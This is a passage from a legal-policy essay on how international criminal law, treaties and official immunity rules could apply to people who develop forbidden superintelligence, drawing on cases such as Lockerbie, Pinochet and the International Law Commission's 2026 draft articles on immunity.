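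A foreign verdict does not prevent the United States from trying someone again for the same conduct. Omar Rezaq hijacked an Egyptian airliner to Malta in 1985 and shot several passengers. A Maltese court sentenced him to 25 years, but Malta released him after about seven. Nigeria then handed him to the FBI, and an American court sentenced him to life in prison. He argued that the Hague hijacking convention's duty to extradite or prosecute allowed only one trial, but a federal appeals court rejected that argument in 1998.

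It is hard to feel sorry for Rezaq, but an engineer who has served her sentence in London should not have to worry about another in California. A complete ban on second trials, however, would let a government protect a favoured AI executive from prosecution everywhere by convicting him and imposing a token fine. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court makes a sensible exception for cases where the first trial was meant to shield the accused.

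### When the government is behind the project

If a government runs the project itself, or quietly protects the company that does, its prosecutors will not charge anyone, and a duty to criminalize achieves nothing at home. This is the most serious objection to relying on national criminal law, and it has considerable historical support.

In 1991 the United States and Britain accused two Libyan intelligence agents of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killing 270 people. Libya offered to try the men itself, as a 1971 treaty on aircraft sabotage seemed to allow, but neither accuser trusted a Libyan court to judge Libyan agents. The Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 1999 Libya handed the men over to a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands, which convicted one and acquitted the other. The pressure worked because no permanent member of the Council vetoed the sanctions,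 but the United States and China could each veto sanctions over their own laboratories.

A powerful government can also retaliate against the country that makes an arrest, and a small country asked to arrest the head of a leading AI laboratory would take that risk into account. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at America's request. China detained two Canadians days later. The case involved American sanctions on Iran that had no equivalent in Canada, but a Canadian judge found double criminality because Meng was accused of lying to a bank, which is fraud in both countries. In September 2021 she reached a deal with American prosecutors and flew home, and China released the two Canadians the same day.

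### Immunity abroad

Officials who travel may also have immunity from foreign courts. Personal immunity protects a few very senior officials completely while they hold office, while functional immunity protects any official for official acts, even after she leaves office.

The leading case on personal immunity is *Arrest Warrant* (2002), which concerned Belgium's warrant for Congo's foreign minister, Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, whose speeches had allegedly incited the killing of Tutsis. The International Court of Justice held by 13 votes to 3 that Belgium had violated his immunity. A serving foreign minister is immune from foreign criminal courts even if the charge is a war crime or a crime against humanity. The court added that he could still be tried at home or before certain international courts. A foreign court could also try him if his government waived the immunity or, for some acts,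 once he had left office.

Suppose a country's defence ministry secretly trains a forbidden model, and the people responsible later visit Paris. French police could not arrest the country's president, who would have personal immunity. The defence minister's position is less clear, because a London judge gave Israel's defence minister personal immunity in 2004, but the International Law Commission, a UN body of 34 legal experts, would limit that immunity to heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers. The director of the laboratory would have to rely on functional immunity.

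The Commission adopted 17 draft articles on the subject in May 2026. The most disputed one removes functional immunity for certain crimes. The International Law Commission's *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction* (2025) lists these as genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, apartheid, torture, enforced disappearance, aggression, slavery and the slave trade. The list does not include building a dangerous technology, so the laboratory director could claim immunity in Paris even under a text that many governments think goes too far.

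Those governments have a point about existing law. The International Law Commission normally works by consensus, but it had to vote on the exceptions to immunity in April 2026. *The 77th Session of the International Law Commission*, by Fedorov, Santalova and Buyankin, reports that the exceptions passed by 23 to 4, with 3 abstentions. The three writers were assistants to the Commission's Russian member, who opposed the exceptions. By his count, only 8 of the 54 national delegations that commented on the exceptions described them as customary law, and 15 said they were not. Lieber Institute's *ILC Draft Articles on Immunity of State Officials* (2026) lists the United States, Russia, Japan and the United Arab Emirates among the states that do not accept them as customary law.

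Claudio Grossman, who led the Commission's work, relied on recent court cases in countries including Germany, France and Argentina. Hua Deng, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Of Continuous Controversies and Unfinished Tasks* (2026), replies that most states have no such cases and that some may have held back from bringing them because they believe immunity applies. A lack of cases is weak evidence for or against immunity. The dispute hardly matters for AI, since no state has prosecuted a foreign official for training a model.

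The great powers have recently become more protective of officials' immunity. In October 2026 Maxim Musikhin, head of the Russian foreign ministry's legal department, told a UN committee that prosecutions under the exceptions would be politically motivated. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported that he cited a declaration Russia and China had signed that year, under which violating an official's immunity can justify countermeasures. On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents declared that state consent and respect for officials' immunities are "of paramount importance" (Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026)).

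A treaty could remove functional immunity among its parties. In 1999 the House of Lords found that the torture convention had done this by implication, when it ruled on Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, whom Spain wanted to try. The convention defines torture as something officials do or allow, so immunity for official acts would have left almost nobody to prosecute. A judge could not reason the same way about a superintelligence treaty, because private companies could still be prosecuted under it. The illustrative article on criminal offences already covers public officials, but it only makes them liable at home, so it would need a separate clause to remove their immunity abroad.

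The United States and China could accept such a clause without contradicting their declaration, because signing a treaty is a form of state consent, but they probably would not want to. They might find it easier to accept the Commission's procedural rules, which *Statement of the Chairperson of the Drafting Committee* (Fife, 2026) describes in detail. Under these rules, France would normally have to notify the director's government before starting proceedings. It could delay if a warning would endanger the investigation, but it would have to give notice immediately once it had her in custody. Her government could then invoke or waive her immunity. The two governments could also agree to transfer the case to her own country's prosecutors. France would then suspend its proceedings without closing them, and could resume them if her government did not pursue the case.

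### What criminal law adds to inspection

Supporters of a duty to criminalize can reply that nobody proposes to rely on criminal law alone. A government that runs a forbidden project breaks its promise to the other parties, who can respond without convicting anyone. Inspectors would look for chips regardless of who owns them. Under Article IX of MIRI's proposed agreement, inspectors could also interview researchers, track where they work, and place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues would even have inspectors check military and intelligence data centres, using methods adapted to protect their secrets.

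Criminal law still helps against some participants in a state project. Private suppliers and financiers abroad usually have no immunity, and a government that denies knowing about a laboratory has little basis to object when other states ask it to prosecute the managers. Officials such as a laboratory director may also reasonably worry that a later government might remove their immunity. Chad did this in 2002, when it told Belgium that Habré, overthrown twelve years earlier, could no longer claim immunity.

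That risk would deter some people, but a government's own criminal code will not stop it if it is determined to build superintelligence and confident of staying in power. Stopping such a government depends almost entirely on inspection and pressure from other states. Penal laws should therefore not be presented as a substitute for inspectors, but this limit does not justify leaving private laboratories unpunished.

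### Extending crimes against humanity

Another way around an unwilling government is to make the conduct a crime under international law itself. The International Law Commission's *Draft Code of Crimes against the Peace and Security of Mankind* (1996) describes such crimes, which include genocide, as punishable "whether or not they are punishable under national law".

In a footnote to Article IX of their agreement, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments explore extending the definition of crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who "deliberately seeks to develop ASI at the expense of the people of Earth". The agreement itself does not include this extension, and the current definition would not cover such conduct.

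The Rome Statute treats acts such as murder, torture and enslavement as crimes against humanity when someone commits them as part of a "widespread or systematic attack directed against any civilian population". The United Nations draft of a separate convention on these crimes repeats this wording. An attack here means a course of conduct involving many such acts, in pursuit of a state's or an organization's policy. A training run involves none of these acts. If the finished system later killed millions of people, prosecutors would struggle to show that developers who had hoped to sell a product had directed an attack against anybody. The definition might fit someone who built a superintelligence in order to exterminate people, but such a developer would probably be rare.

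States could amend the definition, but the rules make this slow and let each party stay out. Without consensus, an amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the Statute's roughly 120 parties, and a change to the list of crimes then binds only those that accept it. The court may not try the crime if it was committed by a national of a party that has refused the amendment, or on that party's territory. The precedent is aggression, which the Statute named in 1998. The parties agreed on a definition in 2010, the court gained jurisdiction in 2018, and most parties have still not accepted the amendment.

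Neither the United States nor China belongs to the court. The court can try their nationals for crimes on a member's territory, so it might be able to try an American working in London if Britain had accepted the amendment. It could not try American or Chinese nationals for work at a laboratory in San Francisco or Beijing unless the Security Council referred the case, and both governments could veto that. The United States has imposed sanctions on the court's judges and prosecutors, and the three presidents' declaration of November 2026 warned the court not to abuse its jurisdiction.

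An international court has the advantage that it may be able to try leaders whom national courts cannot, but states are cautious even there. In 2024 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly called for a special tribunal on Russia's aggression against Ukraine at which personal immunity would not apply (Uribe Bustamante, 2026, *Rethinking Personal Immunities before International Courts*). But the statute that Ukraine and the Council of Europe signed in 2025 postpones the trial of serving heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers.

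The separate convention on crimes against humanity does not seem a better opportunity for an AI clause, although its text is still open. The UN General Assembly decided in December 2024 to begin formal negotiations, after five years of stagnation (Wetzel (2026), in *In Ergänzung zu Rom*). Sadat and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Hope*, urge the convention's supporters to redouble their efforts to keep it strong. An AI clause would give hesitant governments another reason to delay a treaty on mass atrocities, and would still have to meet the requirement of an attack.

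### The Harvard Sussex draft

A treaty crime designed for the purpose is more promising. In the 1990s the Harvard Sussex Program, an academic project on chemical and biological weapons, noticed that neither weapons convention requires a state to prosecute a foreigner who made such weapons abroad and then turned up on its territory. The program's directors, Matthew Meselson and Julian Robinson, drafted a convention to close this gap, with help from three prominent lawyers (Crawford, Dugard and colleagues, in *Draft Convention*). They modelled it on treaties about hijacking, piracy and torture and published it in December 1998, according to the Meselson Archive's *International Criminal Law*.

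The draft, which governments have never adopted, would make it an international crime for anyone to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use these weapons, or to threaten to use them. It would also criminalize ordering the work or knowingly giving it substantial help. An offender could face arrest in any country that had joined, wherever he had acted. The drafters meant to cover soldiers and officials as well as terrorists. The *Commentary to the Draft Convention* expresses the hope that individual liability would add "a new dimension of constraint" to the existing treaties.

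This is often called universal jurisdiction, but a power that states give one another by treaty differs from one that every state already has. The second kind covers only a few crimes, such as piracy and war crimes. In 2003 an American appeals court refused to add terrorism in the case of Ramzi Yousef, who had plotted to blow up airliners over the Pacific. The judges reasoned that states could not agree on what terrorism was. States agree even less about superintelligence. The court upheld Yousef's conviction partly under a treaty on aircraft sabotage, which described the forbidden acts precisely.

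Smaller countries that claimed broad universal jurisdiction have also backed down under pressure from the United States and China, the two countries whose laboratories matter most for superintelligence. Belgium repealed its law in 2003 after complaints against American leaders, when the US defence secretary threatened to block money for NATO's new headquarters in Brussels. Spain narrowed its law in 2014 after a court sought the arrest of Jiang Zemin, China's former president.

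A superintelligence treaty could borrow the Harvard Sussex approach but limit it to cases connected with its parties:

> 1. A party that finds on its territory a person suspected of these offences shall extradite that person or submit the case to its prosecutors without delay, whether or not another party has requested extradition. This duty covers offences committed on any party's territory, or anywhere by any party's nationals, residents or companies.
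> 2. Parties shall treat these offences as included in every extradition treaty between them.
> 3. A final verdict in one party prevents a second trial for the same conduct in another, unless the first trial was meant to shield the accused.
> 4. Officials of a party may not claim immunity for official acts that constitute these offences. Serving heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers keep their personal immunity until they leave office.

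Under the first paragraph, Germany would have to arrest a Canadian who had trained a forbidden model in Toronto, even if Canada did not want to pursue her. Germany would have no such duty toward an Emirati engineer who had worked only in Abu Dhabi while the Emirates stayed outside the treaty, though the earlier optional paragraph might let it prosecute him for an exceptionally large training run. Washington and Beijing would be more likely to strike out the fourth paragraph than any other. The other three would still work without it, but only against people who were not employed by their governments.
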